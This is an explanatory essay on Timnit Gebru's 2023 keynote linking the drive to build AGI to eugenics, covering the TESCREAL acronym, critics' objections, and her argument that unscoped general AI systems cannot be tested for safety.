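# Timnit Gebru's 2023 Talk "Eugenics and the Promise of Utopia through AGI"

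## What was the talk, and what led to it?

"Eugenics and the Promise of Utopia through AGI" is a keynote that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru gave in February 2023 at the first IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), in Raleigh, North Carolina. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a hoped-for AI system that could do most or all intellectual tasks, though the field has no agreed definition. Gebru argued that the drive to build AGI descends from twentieth-century eugenics, the movement to "improve" human populations by controlling who has children. She also argued that nobody can make such a system safe, because nobody can properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything. Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres later set out the argument at length in a paper, which the online journal *First Monday* published in April 2024. They coined the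 word TESCREAL for the paper.

### The conference and the surviving record

SaTML met from 8 to 10 February, and its two programme chairs, Patrick McDaniel and Nicolas Papernot, both work on computer security. Papernot announced in *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022) that the new conference would focus on vulnerabilities inherent in machine-learning systems. IEEE, the engineers' professional association behind the conference, called for papers on new attacks, defences, forensic analysis and methods of verification, with some room for fairness and accountability. The proceedings (IEEE, 2023) include papers on poisoning speech recognisers and planting backdoors in models, as well as a session on fairness and a short one on "responsible AI". A keynote on the history of eugenics was unusual for this audience.

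One attendee account survives, in *Reflections on SaTML 2023* (2023), a blog post by researchers at Arthur, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI models. They thought the theme of the whole meeting was caution. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning researcher, opened it with a retrospective on five years of work on adversarial attacks, and showed the field's familiar picture of a pig that a classifier labels as an airplane. Gebru addressed the more basic question of whether anyone should build these technologies at all, which the Arthur team thought most technical conferences don't ask. They reported that her answer was "a resounding no", directed at people who think AGI is worth attempting. They also noted her claim that even the impression that someone has achieved a form of AGI can harm people.

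The post has nothing more on the keynote. The main record is the video on YouTube. By one viewer's timings, Gebru spends most of the first 37 minutes criticising effective altruism and neighbouring movements, then turns to visions of AGI, and from about minute 47 argues that AGI is inherently unsafe. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's own research institute, links to a 40-minute YouTube talk in which she summarises findings from the joint paper, but does not give the venue. There seems to be no published transcript, official abstract or public record of the exact day she spoke. The proceedings give the keynotes a single page of front matter and contain no keynote paper. The best written evidence of Gebru's wording in early 2023 is therefore second-hand, from reports of two other talks on the same theme, at Stanford a week later and at Middlebury College in April.

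### Gebru's earlier work

Gebru became known for her work in AI ethics, the study of harms from existing AI systems, such as discrimination, exploited labour and concentrated power. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

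Two other papers, both on the reading list for Gebru's interview with the podcast Reimagining the Internet, deal with documentation. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Gebru and six co-authors, proposes that every dataset come with a document stating why and how its makers collected it, what it contains and which uses to avoid. *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, by Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others, proposes a similar document for trained models, including how well they perform for different groups of people. Both papers assume that a user can judge a system only after its builders have said what it is for. Gebru uses the same assumption in the keynote to argue against AGI.

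Outside the field, Gebru is best known for her departure from Google. She was co-lead of its ethical AI team when she and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the programs trained on huge amounts of text that now power chatbots. Google wanted the paper withdrawn, and Gebru refused. On 2 December 2020, after a long disagreement, the company forced her out, according to MIT Technology Review (2020); Google maintained that she had resigned. Within two weeks, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 outsiders had signed a petition against what they called a dismissal. In 2021 Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Its website, as quoted in The Stanford Daily's *‘Utopia for Whom?’* (2023), describes the institute as rooted in the belief that "AI is not inevitable, its harms are preventable".

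### How effective altruism became the target

None of this work was about eugenics or AGI. Gebru explained how she came to those subjects at an online event in July 2023. The magazine Truthdig published the transcript as *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. More than ten years before the event, someone had described to her effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. She disliked it at once because it seemed to her to replace the people around the giver with an abstract "global something". Some time later, an acquaintance came back from an EA conference and told her that the investor Peter Thiel had given the keynote and had called AI the most important thing to work on. The reasoning, as the acquaintance explained it, was that so many people will live in the future that preventing a superintelligent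 machine from wiping out humanity comes before everything else, even if there is only a minute chance that somebody builds one and a minute chance that it wants to wipe out humanity.

Gebru thought this ridiculous. She did not yet know the word, but she had encountered longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. The danger her acquaintance described is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. *Longtermism and Eugenics*, a primer Torres published in Truthdig the week before the keynote, explains the arithmetic behind longtermist concern with such risks. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, estimated that the universe could hold some 10^58 simulated people, whereas about 117 billion humans have lived so far. If one accepts Bostrom's estimate and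 counts a possible future life the same as a present one, lowering the chance of extinction by one part in 10^40 is worth 10^18 lives in expectation, far more than any charity for the living could save. Torres distinguishes moderate longtermism, which treats the far future as one key moral priority, from radical longtermism, which holds that nothing matters more. Only the radical kind fully accepts the conclusion that reducing extinction risk outweighs helping people alive today.

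People who reason like this helped to build up AI safety, the work of preventing serious harm from advanced AI, though in this debate the term usually means the community that worries about loss of control or extinction. Many of its members don't rely on this reasoning, since extinction would also kill everyone now alive. For years Gebru could ignore this community. Colleagues laughed when Elon Musk compared AI to summoning the devil, and nobody in her part of the field had to take money from people who held these views. By her account, that changed because of who came to fund and build AI. The founders of DeepMind set out to create AGI with Thiel and Musk among their funders. OpenAI followed in 2015, promising to build AGI for everyone's benefit, and the announcement made Gebru so angry that she wrote herself a long letter about it. Then a group left OpenAI to found Anthropic, which raised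 hundreds of millions of dollars from investors close to EA. By 2023 she felt that these people were "preventing me from doing my job".

In October 2021 Torres, who had identified as a longtermist until about 2019, published an essay against longtermism in the magazine *Aeon*. Gebru's public criticism began that winter with a Twitter thread that quoted the essay and attacked longtermism and the AI safety field. The thread grew out of a discussion about comparing sentient AIs to people with disabilities. One effective altruist asked the others to answer kindly and thoughtfully, and warned that personal attacks on a respected researcher would make the movement look bad. Another answered and agreed that the present harms of technology deserve work too. Some thought this conceded too much, and that Gebru's way of arguing had so little in common with theirs that no concession would win her over.

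A year later, events gave Gebru a much larger audience. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the best-known follower of "earning to give", the EA advice to take a lucrative career and donate the proceeds. William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of EA's founders, had persuaded him to do this over lunch in 2012. Gebru's Wired essay, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), came out on 30 November, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. Reporters were busy with the fraud, and Gebru wrote that they had paid less attention to EA's influence on AI research. In her view, EA was "creating a race to proliferate harmful systems" in the name of safety.

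The essay's full text was soon on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, where members could respond. One member treated its complaints as problems to solve: the carbon footprint of training, propaganda from language models, abuse of image generators, unemployment, and the concentration of power in whichever organisations deployed AGI. The member also granted that an unclear path to safe AI could lead to a dystopia as easily as to a utopia. This response was friendlier than the reception the thread had received, but it addressed the listed harms more than the charge that funding for AI safety was itself speeding up the race.

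### The paper with Torres and the acronym

Gebru approached Torres about writing a paper together. She recalled at the Truthdig event that she had proposed showing how eugenic thought influences the AGI movement, from people's reasons for wanting AGI to what they imagine it will do. Neither of them has given a date for the approach, but it presumably came before the Raleigh keynote, since the keynote and the eventual paper have almost the same title.

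Gebru expected to find a loose connection between eugenics and AGI. She already knew that writers had traced eugenic undertones in AI back to the people who named the field in the 1950s, and talk of saving humanity had irritated her for years. But she was surprised by how direct the connection looked once she read the early literature on AGI, starting with a 2007 book co-edited by Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term. Torres had spent years inside the longtermist community and had written a history of ideas about human extinction, but still said they were surprised by how common the old eugenicists' attitudes were in that community.

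Gebru and Torres came up with the acronym TESCREAL to solve a drafting problem. Many of the people they discussed belonged to several movements, and they had to list the affiliations each time they introduced someone. Torres gave the example of Bostrom, a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement of the 1990s, expected a technological singularity, was close to the modern cosmist Goertzel, had ties to the rationalist and EA communities, and helped to found longtermism. His institute at Oxford also shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Gebru complained that they could never get to the point, because every paragraph had to begin by recalling what section two had said about somebody. They replaced the lists with the initials of the seven movements, from transhumanism to longtermism.

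Because the label was coined to save space in a draft, it doesn't necessarily refer to a single ideology. The Bostrom example shows only that one man belonged to many overlapping groups. Torres also makes the stronger claim that the bundle is a cohesive entity that has lasted from the late 1980s to the present.

### Whether the keynote came first

Torres and Gebru had both publicly linked longtermism to eugenics before Gebru spoke in Raleigh. Torres's article *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* appeared in Truthdig on 23 January 2023, two weeks after Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had sent to an Extropian mailing list in 1996. In it, Torres called longtermism "eugenics on steroids" and credited Gebru with saying repeatedly on Twitter that it was "rooted in eugenics". The primer followed on 4 February.

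Both articles, however, focus on longtermists' remarks about race and intelligence and on their intellectual ancestry, and mention AI only in passing. Torres does not argue in either that the goal of building AGI grew out of eugenics, and neither article contains the word TESCREAL. The *Wired* essay had connected EA to the AI race. The keynote is the earliest dated occasion on which Gebru is known to have combined these two arguments into one thesis about where AGI came from, although she was active on Twitter and may well have posted it there earlier.

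She soon repeated the argument. On 15 February she spoke to about 150 people at Stanford, where students had been arranging the visit since the previous school year. Speaking about the future that technology companies promise, she asked, "utopia for whom?" On 24 April she gave a virtual talk at Middlebury titled "Eugenics and the Promise of Utopia through Artificial General Intelligence", as Ellingwood recorded in *A Discussion of AI, Eugenics, and Their Risky Futures* (2023). According to *Learning from Timnit Gebru*, a second set of notes on that evening, she asked the same question there.

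Meanwhile the acronym TESCREAL had spread. By 15 June, when Torres closed the Truthdig series with an essay explaining it, the *Financial Times*, Business Insider and VentureBeat had all used or looked into it, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile, as Torres (2023) noted in *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century*. Truthdig hosted a live discussion between Gebru and Torres on 28 July. DAIR credits their paper with coining the term in 2023, but *First Monday* did not publish the paper until April 2024, so for most of a year people argued about TESCREAL based on talks, tweets and magazine articles.

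## How does the talk connect AGI to eugenics?

Mike Solana, a hostile viewer, gives the fullest written account of the keynote's history lesson in *Robots are Racist* (2023), published in the newsletter Pirate Wires. He reduces the talk to a syllogism: all present-day utopian thinking descends from nineteenth-century eugenics, everyone working on AGI wants to build a utopia, and so everyone working on AGI is a eugenicist. Gebru and Torres reject that conclusion in the 2024 paper. They grant that many people in the field don't hold these views and may not know how close they are to people who do. According to Anuja Jaiswal's summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2025), they claim that "TESCREAList ideologies drive the AGI race", whatever individual engineers believe.

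### The argument step by step

The paper contains the most complete version of the argument. Solana reports some of its steps from the keynote, and people who heard Gebru at Stanford and Middlebury recorded others.

1. Francis Galton, a cousin of Charles Darwin, argued in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) that if people with desirable traits had more children than everyone else, those traits would spread. He named the project eugenics in 1883. Positive eugenics encouraged the favoured to have large families, for instance through American "fitter family" contests. Negative eugenics stopped others from having children at all. California sterilised some 20,000 people against their will from 1909 onwards and did not formally end its programme until 1979, as Torres recounts in Truthdig's *A Short History of Eugenics*. Gebru and Torres call this the first wave. In Raleigh, according to Solana, Gebru traced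 AGI back to it, spoke about the Californian sterilisations and remarked that IQ tests are "quite racist".

2. In the 1970s genetic engineering suggested a faster method. The old eugenicists had to change how a whole society reproduced, over many generations, whereas parents who could select or edit genes might change their own children in one. Gebru and Torres call this the second wave and date it to the 1990s. Others call it liberal eugenics, because parents choose and no state compels them. Katie Macalintal's *Learning from Timnit Gebru*, a student's notes on the Middlebury talk, describes both waves, and Gebru was already using the phrase "first wave eugenics" at Stanford, a week after the keynote.

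3. The biologist Julian Huxley connects the old eugenics to transhumanism. He popularised that word in a 1957 essay, in which he wrote that "the human species can, if it wishes, transcend itself", and he presided over the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. The theologian Oliver Dürr, writing in Seen & Unseen, dates Huxley's first use of the word to 1951. Dürr also quotes him telling a symposium in 1962 that civilisation was becoming "dysgenic", meaning that the population's hereditary quality was declining, and calling for new techniques of reproduction. Huxley therefore held both ideas at the same time. This step comes from the paper and Torres's articles, not from reports of the keynote.

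4. Organised transhumanism began in the late 1980s, and Gebru and Torres tie six neighbouring movements to it. Solana confirms that Gebru presented all seven in Raleigh. Most of the details here come from Globaia's digest of the paper.
   - Transhumanists want people to use technology to become "posthuman", with much longer lives and stronger minds.
   - Extropians, whose institute Max More and Tom Morrow founded in 1988, were the first organised transhumanists and added a faith in free markets and limitless growth.
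   - Singularitarians expect an AI to improve itself until it far surpasses people, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts for 2045.
   - Cosmists, in the modern sense, want posthumans and sentient machines to spread through space and re-engineer the universe.
   - Rationalists train themselves to reason without bias, and gathered around LessWrong, a site that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009.
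   - Effective altruists bring their calculations to AI: their career-advice organisation now puts AI safety and AI governance at the top of its list.
   - Longtermists extend those calculations to the digital people of the far future.

5. Ben Goertzel brings the line to AGI. He took part in the Extropian movement, co-edited the 2007 book on AGI that had so surprised Gebru, and published *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010, in which he looked forward to sentient AI and to an indefinite lifespan for people who leave biology behind. He called his goal "transhuman AGI". Gebru's reading, at the Truthdig event, was that he wants AGI in order to create "post-humans that are not even human", and this is why she called the link to eugenics direct. The paper repeats the point. Reports of the keynote do not supply it.

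6. Eugenicists promised a perfected humanity and warned of degeneration. H. G. Wells, himself a eugenicist, imagined the decline in *The Time Machine* (1895), where humanity has split into two subhuman species. People who promote AGI likewise expect paradise if someone builds it correctly and extinction if someone gets it wrong. Gebru told the Stanford audience that AGI and eugenics "both talk about utopia and apocalypse", and she later used Elon Musk as her example: in her telling, he predicts catastrophe whenever somebody else controls the leading company, and then starts his own. For the keynote, Solana reports mainly the utopian half. Gebru described a future of trillions of simulated people and said that, on this reasoning, failing to build AGI would amount to the greatest genocide in history. Solana objects that Bostrom and Yudkowsky are known for warning against AGI.

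7. Gebru and Torres say that the prejudices of the first wave survive in these movements. The best-known example, which Gebru used in Raleigh, is Bostrom's 1996 email to the Extropians. Bostrom, then a 23-year-old graduate student, wrote that Black people were "more stupid" than white people and then used a racial slur. When Torres's Truthdig primer mentions his apology, it puts the word "apologized" in quotation marks, on the grounds that Bostrom did not retract the suggestion that some racial groups might be less intelligent for genetic reasons.

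8. Money carries these ideas into the industry. Gebru and Torres name current and former billionaires, among them Musk, Peter Thiel and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who have together put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle and so paid for much research aimed at AGI. Macalintal's notes show that Gebru made the funding argument at Middlebury.

### Four claims and their evidence

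According to Jaiswal, Gebru and Torres's paper draws on the writings of leading figures in the AGI movement, investigative journalism about projects and the financial ties between organisations, and secondary literature on the history of eugenics and transhumanism. Gebru and Torres use this material to support four separate claims: that the AGI movement descends from eugenics, that the seven movements share members, that eugenic attitudes persist in these movements, and that eugenic ideas are a reason why people are building AGI.

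Showing that one movement descends from another requires documents in which later thinkers take up the ideas of earlier ones. Huxley comes close to providing this for transhumanism, but the evidence is weaker for later movements. Torres's own primer traces effective altruism to Peter Singer's 1972 essay on famine relief and to a few philosophers who began comparing charities in the 2000s, with no eugenicist in between. Torres has pointed out elsewhere that Singer also defended infanticide for some disabled babies, but that is evidence of a shared attitude and doesn't show that anyone got the idea of comparing charities from Galton. Torres's later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, also gives the movement a second ancestor, nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism, and a movement with several ancestors may have inherited little from any one of them.

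Overlapping membership is much easier to prove, since mailing lists, shared offices and grant records are enough. Hardly anyone disputes it for central figures such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky. But someone's affiliations don't show which of them motivates their actions, and Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the TESCREAL label is informative at all.

Gebru and Torres call discriminatory attitudes "pervasive" in the community. Quotations can document shared attitudes but can't show how common they are, so this claim would need a survey or a systematic sample, preferably with a comparison group of other academics or engineers. Their stronger evidence includes PELTIV ("Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value"), a scoring system listed by Globaia that the Centre for Effective Altruism tried out. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported that under this system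 a candidate with an IQ of 100 lost points, and that only people above 120 could earn any. People working on poverty or climate change got low values, and people working on AI got the highest. An organisation designed and tested the system, so it can't be attributed to one young man's prejudice, although a trial is not a settled policy.

The paper also cites Bostrom's 2002 article on existential risk, which lists "dysgenic pressures" (the worry that less intelligent people will have more children than others) alongside nuclear war. One effective altruist replied online that a list of every conceivable catastrophe will include some implausible ones. This is a fair defence of listing the scenario, but it doesn't explain why Bostrom used the eugenicists' term for it.

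The conclusion depends on people's motives for building AGI. On DAIR's page for the paper, the thesis is about the values that motivate much of the work towards AGI, and the other three claims could all be true even if people in the field wanted AGI for money or out of curiosity. Evidence of the motive would be founders of AGI projects stating their reasons, ideally in private or before anybody was watching, or making decisions that only make sense if they had this motive. Goertzel's writings come closest, but Gebru herself said that he "wasn't super influential" in her part of AI, and someone would still have to show that he influenced today's leading companies. For those companies she relies mostly on affiliation, for example when she places DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg in the bundle. And when she closed the Truthdig event, she traced the dangers of present systems to "imperialism,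 colonization, centralization of power, maximizing profit", all of which can motivate companies that have no interest in posthumans.

Wanting a machine cleverer than people is also different from wanting better people, since a computer program has no heredity to improve. Gebru connects the two by arguing, as The Stanford Daily reported, that transhumanism is inherently discriminatory because anyone who defines what an enhanced human is like also creates a hierarchy of humans, as the first eugenicists did. This argument fits Goertzel, who wants AGI as a successor to humanity, better than it fits a company that wants to automate office work. *Learning from Timnit Gebru*, by another Middlebury student, accepts what Gebru said about exploited workers but asks for more evidence before equating everyone in these groups with eugenicists.

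### Objections to the history

Even if AGI did descend from eugenics, that wouldn't make it a bad idea, because an idea's origin does not settle its merit. Galton and his protégé Karl Pearson also shaped the statistics that machine learning depends on, and nobody proposes to give up regression for that reason. Gebru and Torres can answer that they don't argue from origins alone. They say the old attitudes are still present and still do harm, and Gebru's point about hierarchy doesn't depend on Galton. But then that point has to persuade people by itself, and the history serves as a warning about what to look for. An argument from origins would also count against Gebru and Torres's own view, since the EA Forum post *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* uses the same method to trace their talk of millenarianism, the expectation of a coming perfect age, to theological and ideological debates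 of the early and mid twentieth century.

Defenders of genetic choice object that liberal eugenics lacks the state coercion that made the old kind monstrous. At the Truthdig event, Torres replied that there were good arguments that a liberal programme would in practice become "very illiberal" and restrict freedom, but did not go into them. Other critics suggest this could happen because, once some parents select for a trait, children without it face a new stigma and families who can't pay fall behind. In Truthdig, Torres also argues that promoters of each new version of eugenics promise that, unlike the last, it will be properly scientific and free of prejudice. History gives this argument some support, because democracies kept sterilising people long after the Nazis' defeat. Sweden continued until 1975, and Japan forcibly sterilised over 16,500 people under a law passed in 1948 and repealed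 only in 1996. But these were all state programmes of the old type. They are a reason to distrust governments that promise a humane eugenics, but are weaker evidence of what happens when parents choose for themselves.

The dates count against the claim that AGI grew out of these movements. In 1955, John McCarthy and three colleagues wrote the proposal for the Dartmouth summer workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. They conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. That was more than thirty years before the Extropy Institute and about fifty before Goertzel's book. *Timeline of the AGI Movement* also begins in the 1950s, with the attempt to create "human-like intelligence", and Solana adds that films had made the superintelligent machine familiar to everybody long ago.

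Gebru anticipated some of this at the Truthdig event, where she named McCarthy as the starting point for earlier writing on eugenicist undertones in AI and called California the "mecca of eugenics" in the twentieth century. She did not say what McCarthy had written or done, and being in California proves little about anyone's reasons for building a machine. Since she found a direct link only in Goertzel, her account supports a narrower thesis than the one Solana attacked. It supports the claim that people with transhumanist aims revived an old ambition in the 2000s, gave it a new name and found money for it. If so, eugenics is part of the history of the present AGI race, but the original ambition had other sources, which is compatible with what happened at Dartmouth.

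### The charge of conspiracy thinking

James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, attacked the TESCREAL framework in their essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They write from the left and share some of Gebru and Torres's criticisms, especially of the Silicon Valley elite. But they argue that Gebru and Torres have combined separate philosophies into one toxic bundle promoted by a cabal of rich men, and that this is how conspiracy theorists explain the world. They also say that each philosophy has a progressive wing, which Gebru and Torres ignore, and that condemning them all together discourages people from thinking about emerging technologies just when they need to. Hughes and Sennesh returned to the subject in the 2025 Bungacast podcast episode *Are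 we living in fast times?*, where the first question was what is wrong with the acronym.

An EA Forum member replied that the conspiracy charge was itself in bad faith. The member agreed that including cosmism was a stretch, but thought the other links between the movements were obvious and that nearly all the labels fit both Yudkowsky and Bostrom. In the member's view, Gebru and Torres might be exaggerating, or blurring liberal eugenics with the violent kind, but putting people into an unflattering category is ordinary politics. The reply seems right about the word "conspiracy". A conspiracy theory needs a secret plan, and at the Truthdig event Gebru described open association, in which people attended the same conferences and joined one another's movements. The reply does not address the complaint about the progressive wings. If many transhumanists, like Hughes, want enhancement together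 with social equality, then Gebru and Torres have sampled the movement selectively, which weakens their claim about shared attitudes in particular.

### What *Superintelligence* says about breeding

The same Forum member cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) as evidence that these communities support liberal eugenics, saying it contained a whole chapter on raising human intelligence through selective breeding. Another reader checked and found a single paragraph on selective breeding, in a section on biological enhancement. In that paragraph, Bostrom says that any large eugenics programme would face "major political and moral hurdles" and would need many generations unless the selection were extremely strong, and that biotechnology would make it pointless long before then.

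The first member admitted to misremembering and changed "selective breeding" to "genetic selection", but kept the wording about a whole chapter, which drew a second correction. The chapter, "Paths to superintelligence", has five sections, on artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological cognition, brain–computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. The critic added that Bostrom is asking there how superintelligence might come about, and that describing a route does not mean recommending it.

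The corrections are sound, and anyone who cites the chapter as advocacy has misread it. Still, the paragraph gives Gebru and Torres some support. Bostrom mentions the moral hurdles, but he sets selective breeding aside because it is slow and turns to methods that could work within a few generations or sooner. This is very nearly the change from first-wave to second-wave eugenics that Gebru and Torres describe. A reader who already thinks genetic enhancement is wrong will notice how calmly he makes the change. But the chapter presents genetic selection as an alternative to building an AI, so the passage is not evidence that people build AI because they wish to breed better humans.

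## Why does Gebru say that AGI cannot be made safe?

Towards the end of the talk, Gebru makes an engineering argument that does not depend on her claims about eugenics. Engineers show that a product is safe by testing it against the uses and conditions they designed it for. Gebru argues that AGI has no agreed definition and is supposed to do anything, so nobody can specify those uses and conditions or design the tests. She told the Stanford audience that trying to build AGI is "an inherently unsafe practice" and that AI should instead consist of "well-scoped, well-defined systems", according to The Stanford Daily. She and Torres make the same case in the abstract of their 2024 paper, which the Center for Genetics and Society reposted. They write that engineers can evaluate a system with specific applications by standard principles, whereas undefined systems "cannot be appropriately tested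 for safety".

### Rival definitions

At Middlebury, Gebru compared definitions of AGI from OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, AI entrepreneur Peter Voss, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the field's standard textbook. Macalintal's notes include only Gebru's conclusions, not the definitions. Gebru concluded that the term is not well defined and that every version promotes a "God can do anything" mindset.

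Definitions of AGI differ widely. OpenAI's charter, as quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Russell and Norvig's textbook refers to a "universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment", a phrase that Gebru and Torres use in their paper. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) mentions a financial definition. According to press reports, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that AGI would exist once OpenAI had systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. A tester could check the charter's definition by comparing a system with human workers, job by job. Checking the textbook's would require trials in every possible environment, which nobody could finish. Checking the profit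 definition would require only financial records.

Still, disagreement about the word matters less than Gebru suggests, because people can examine the particular models that companies release, whatever anyone calls them. Generality is the more serious problem. If a company won't say what its model is for, testers have nothing to measure it against.

### A capacitor and a chatbot

A capacitor, a part that stores electric charge, comes with a datasheet. The datasheet might list a maximum of 25 volts, a temperature range of −40 to 105 °C, and a lifetime of 2,000 hours at the highest temperature. The manufacturer can test this by putting a thousand capacitors in an oven at 105 °C, applying 25 volts and counting the failures after 2,000 hours. If a buyer applies 50 volts and the part bursts, the mistake is clearly the buyer's. Gebru and her co-authors had this kind of document in mind when they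 proposed datasheets for datasets.

Now suppose a company releases a chatbot and invites people to ask it anything. One user wants a wedding speech. Another wants the right dose of paracetamol for a feverish toddler, and a third, writing in Tigrinya, wants to know whether a legal notice is genuine. The company may have tried medical questions in English and found that 2 per cent of the answers were dangerous, but this tells the third user very little. The overall chance of failure is a sum over all the uses *u* that people make of the system:

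P(failure) = Σ p(*u*) × f(*u*)

Here p(*u*) is the share of requests of kind *u*, and f(*u*) is how often the system fails at them. The capacitor's datasheet limits *u* to a few conditions, and the manufacturer measures f under each. For the chatbot, nobody knows p before release, p changes as people discover new uses, and nobody has measured f for most uses. The total can also be small even when f is very high for requests in Tigrinya, because few of the users write in it.

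Gebru and Torres apply the argument to existing chatbots as well as to AGI. Jaiswal quotes them as saying that the quest for a "machine-god" has already produced systems that are "unscoped and thus unsafe". They add that the enormous datasets behind these systems make the problem worse, because builders are less likely to document or understand data on that scale. Literary Hub's *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine* gives contrasting examples of well-scoped and well-tested machine learning, such as spell-checkers and image processing that helps radiologists decide which parts of a scan need most attention.

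A narrow scope doesn't make a system good, however. The face programs in *Gender Shades* had one task and did it badly for darker-skinned women. OpenAI's detector for text written by ChatGPT also had one task. At the Truthdig event, Gebru complained that people used such tools to accuse students falsely before OpenAI quietly withdrew its own. The narrow tasks made both failures easy to find because anyone could compare the programs' answers with the truth. But testing can't settle whether a task is worth doing. Gebru has long argued that police can misuse an accurate face recogniser.

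An untestable system might still be safe, so the argument shows only that nobody could know that it is. But engineers normally expect the builder to supply evidence of safety, and they don't open a bridge that nobody can inspect. If AI companies have the same duty, Gebru only has to show that AGI can't be tested.

### "Utopia for whom?"

A system could pass every test and still have harmed people while companies were building it. Gebru's question "utopia for whom?" is partly about these people. Madeleine Gallop, another student at the Middlebury talk, noted that Gebru put funding for AGI at over $10 billion and then described the harms: data taken without permission, environmental damage, and workers abroad who moderate horrific content for little pay. At the Truthdig event, Gebru spoke about Kenyan workers who had filtered ChatGPT's outputs. One had said that five months of this work affected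 his mental state so badly that he lost his family. She also argued that AI companies take artists' work without consent and use it to replace them, while the money and control go to a few corporations.

Most of these harms have little to do with generality. A company could use artists' pictures without permission to train a program that only draws cartoons. Another could pay its data workers well, license every picture and still try to build AGI. The remedies Gebru proposed at Truthdig are ordinary regulations that aren't specific to AGI either. She wanted companies to show where their data came from and get people's consent in advance, and regulators to make it harder to exploit labour. At Stanford she predicted that if AI tools had to be ethical, many organisations would decide they were "not worth it". This may be true of a company that had to pay every writer and artist whose work it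 used. Raising data workers' wages seems less likely to have that effect, because those wages are small compared with the cost of computing.

Centralised power is different, because a single model for everything could replace many separate suppliers. Gebru's example was translation.

### One model for 200 languages

In July 2022, Meta released a translation model, NLLB-200 ("No Language Left Behind"). *Meta Announces the Launch of NLLB-200, a Language AI Model* (Benamara, 2022) repeated the company's claim of state-of-the-art results in 200 languages, 55 of them African. *Combating Harmful Hype in Natural Language Processing* (Hadgu, Azunre and Gebru, 2023) responded that such announcements mislead the public into thinking that big companies have solved translation, and so draw funding away from small organisations that serve their own communities.

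All three had a stake in the dispute. Asmelash Teka Hadgu is a fellow at Gebru's institute and co-founded one of those organisations, Lesan, which makes translation systems for languages such as Amharic and Tigrinya, according to Scientific American's *Stories by Asmelash Teka Hadgu*. Gebru told People of Color in Tech (2025) that she had partnered with Lesan on language tools after leaving Google. Paul Azunre works at Ghana NLP, which makes the translator Khaya.

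They began with Meta's training data. About half of the Amharic sentences that Meta had paired with English came with a web address, and almost 20 per cent of the sentences with addresses came from eight sites. None of the eight publishes Amharic written by people, so the three inferred that these sentences were machine translations. In Meta's evaluation data, they found Amharic sentences that Google Translate turned into exactly the English in the dataset. They suspected that annotators had used Google Translate, though they had not yet counted how often this happened.

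Then they tested a reduced version of the model on Twi, a Ghanaian language with about nine million speakers. Meta offered settings called "Akan" and "Twi" for two dialects, although both names apply to both dialects. The BLEU scores below measure how closely a translation matches a human one; higher is better.

| System | Into Twi, everyday speech | Into Twi, news | From Twi, everyday speech | From Twi, news |
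|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khaya | 15.2 | 8.47 | 29.7 | 8.30 |
| Google Translate | 15.6 | 8.62 | 28.0 | 18.4 |
| Meta, "Akan" setting | 1.71 | 6.10 | 6.90 | 10.3 |
| Meta, "Twi" setting | 8.12 | 7.02 | 2.95 | 8.38 |

Meta's model did badly on everyday speech, which supports the charge that Meta claimed too much. The case for small local systems is weaker. Google's multilingual system beat Khaya in three of the four comparisons, even Meta's model beat Khaya on news translated from Twi, and the everyday sentences came from a dataset that Azunre helped to build. Hadgu and colleagues give no scores for Lesan and no figures for lost funding, and in their conclusion they call reduced investment a "potential outcome".

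Hadgu's slides for a United Nations conference, *Reclaiming Open Science in the Age of AI*, describe Lesan's different approach, which is to use curated data, attend to dialects and pay contributors fairly. This is a good description of a well-scoped system. But the Twi experiment shows that outsiders can test a very broad model once they choose a particular use. Meta could have run the same test before it announced its results.

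### Testing general models in 2026

Gebru also doubted that broad models would work. She said at Stanford that big technology companies build as if they had "one model for everything", and that "They can't do that". Later developments have contradicted her. General models now prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians, and they write much of the software at the companies that build them. Some can control simulated robots. Gebru also said at Stanford that people might not want such a model even if companies could build one. And every new ability makes the testing problem she raised harder, because it adds uses to test.

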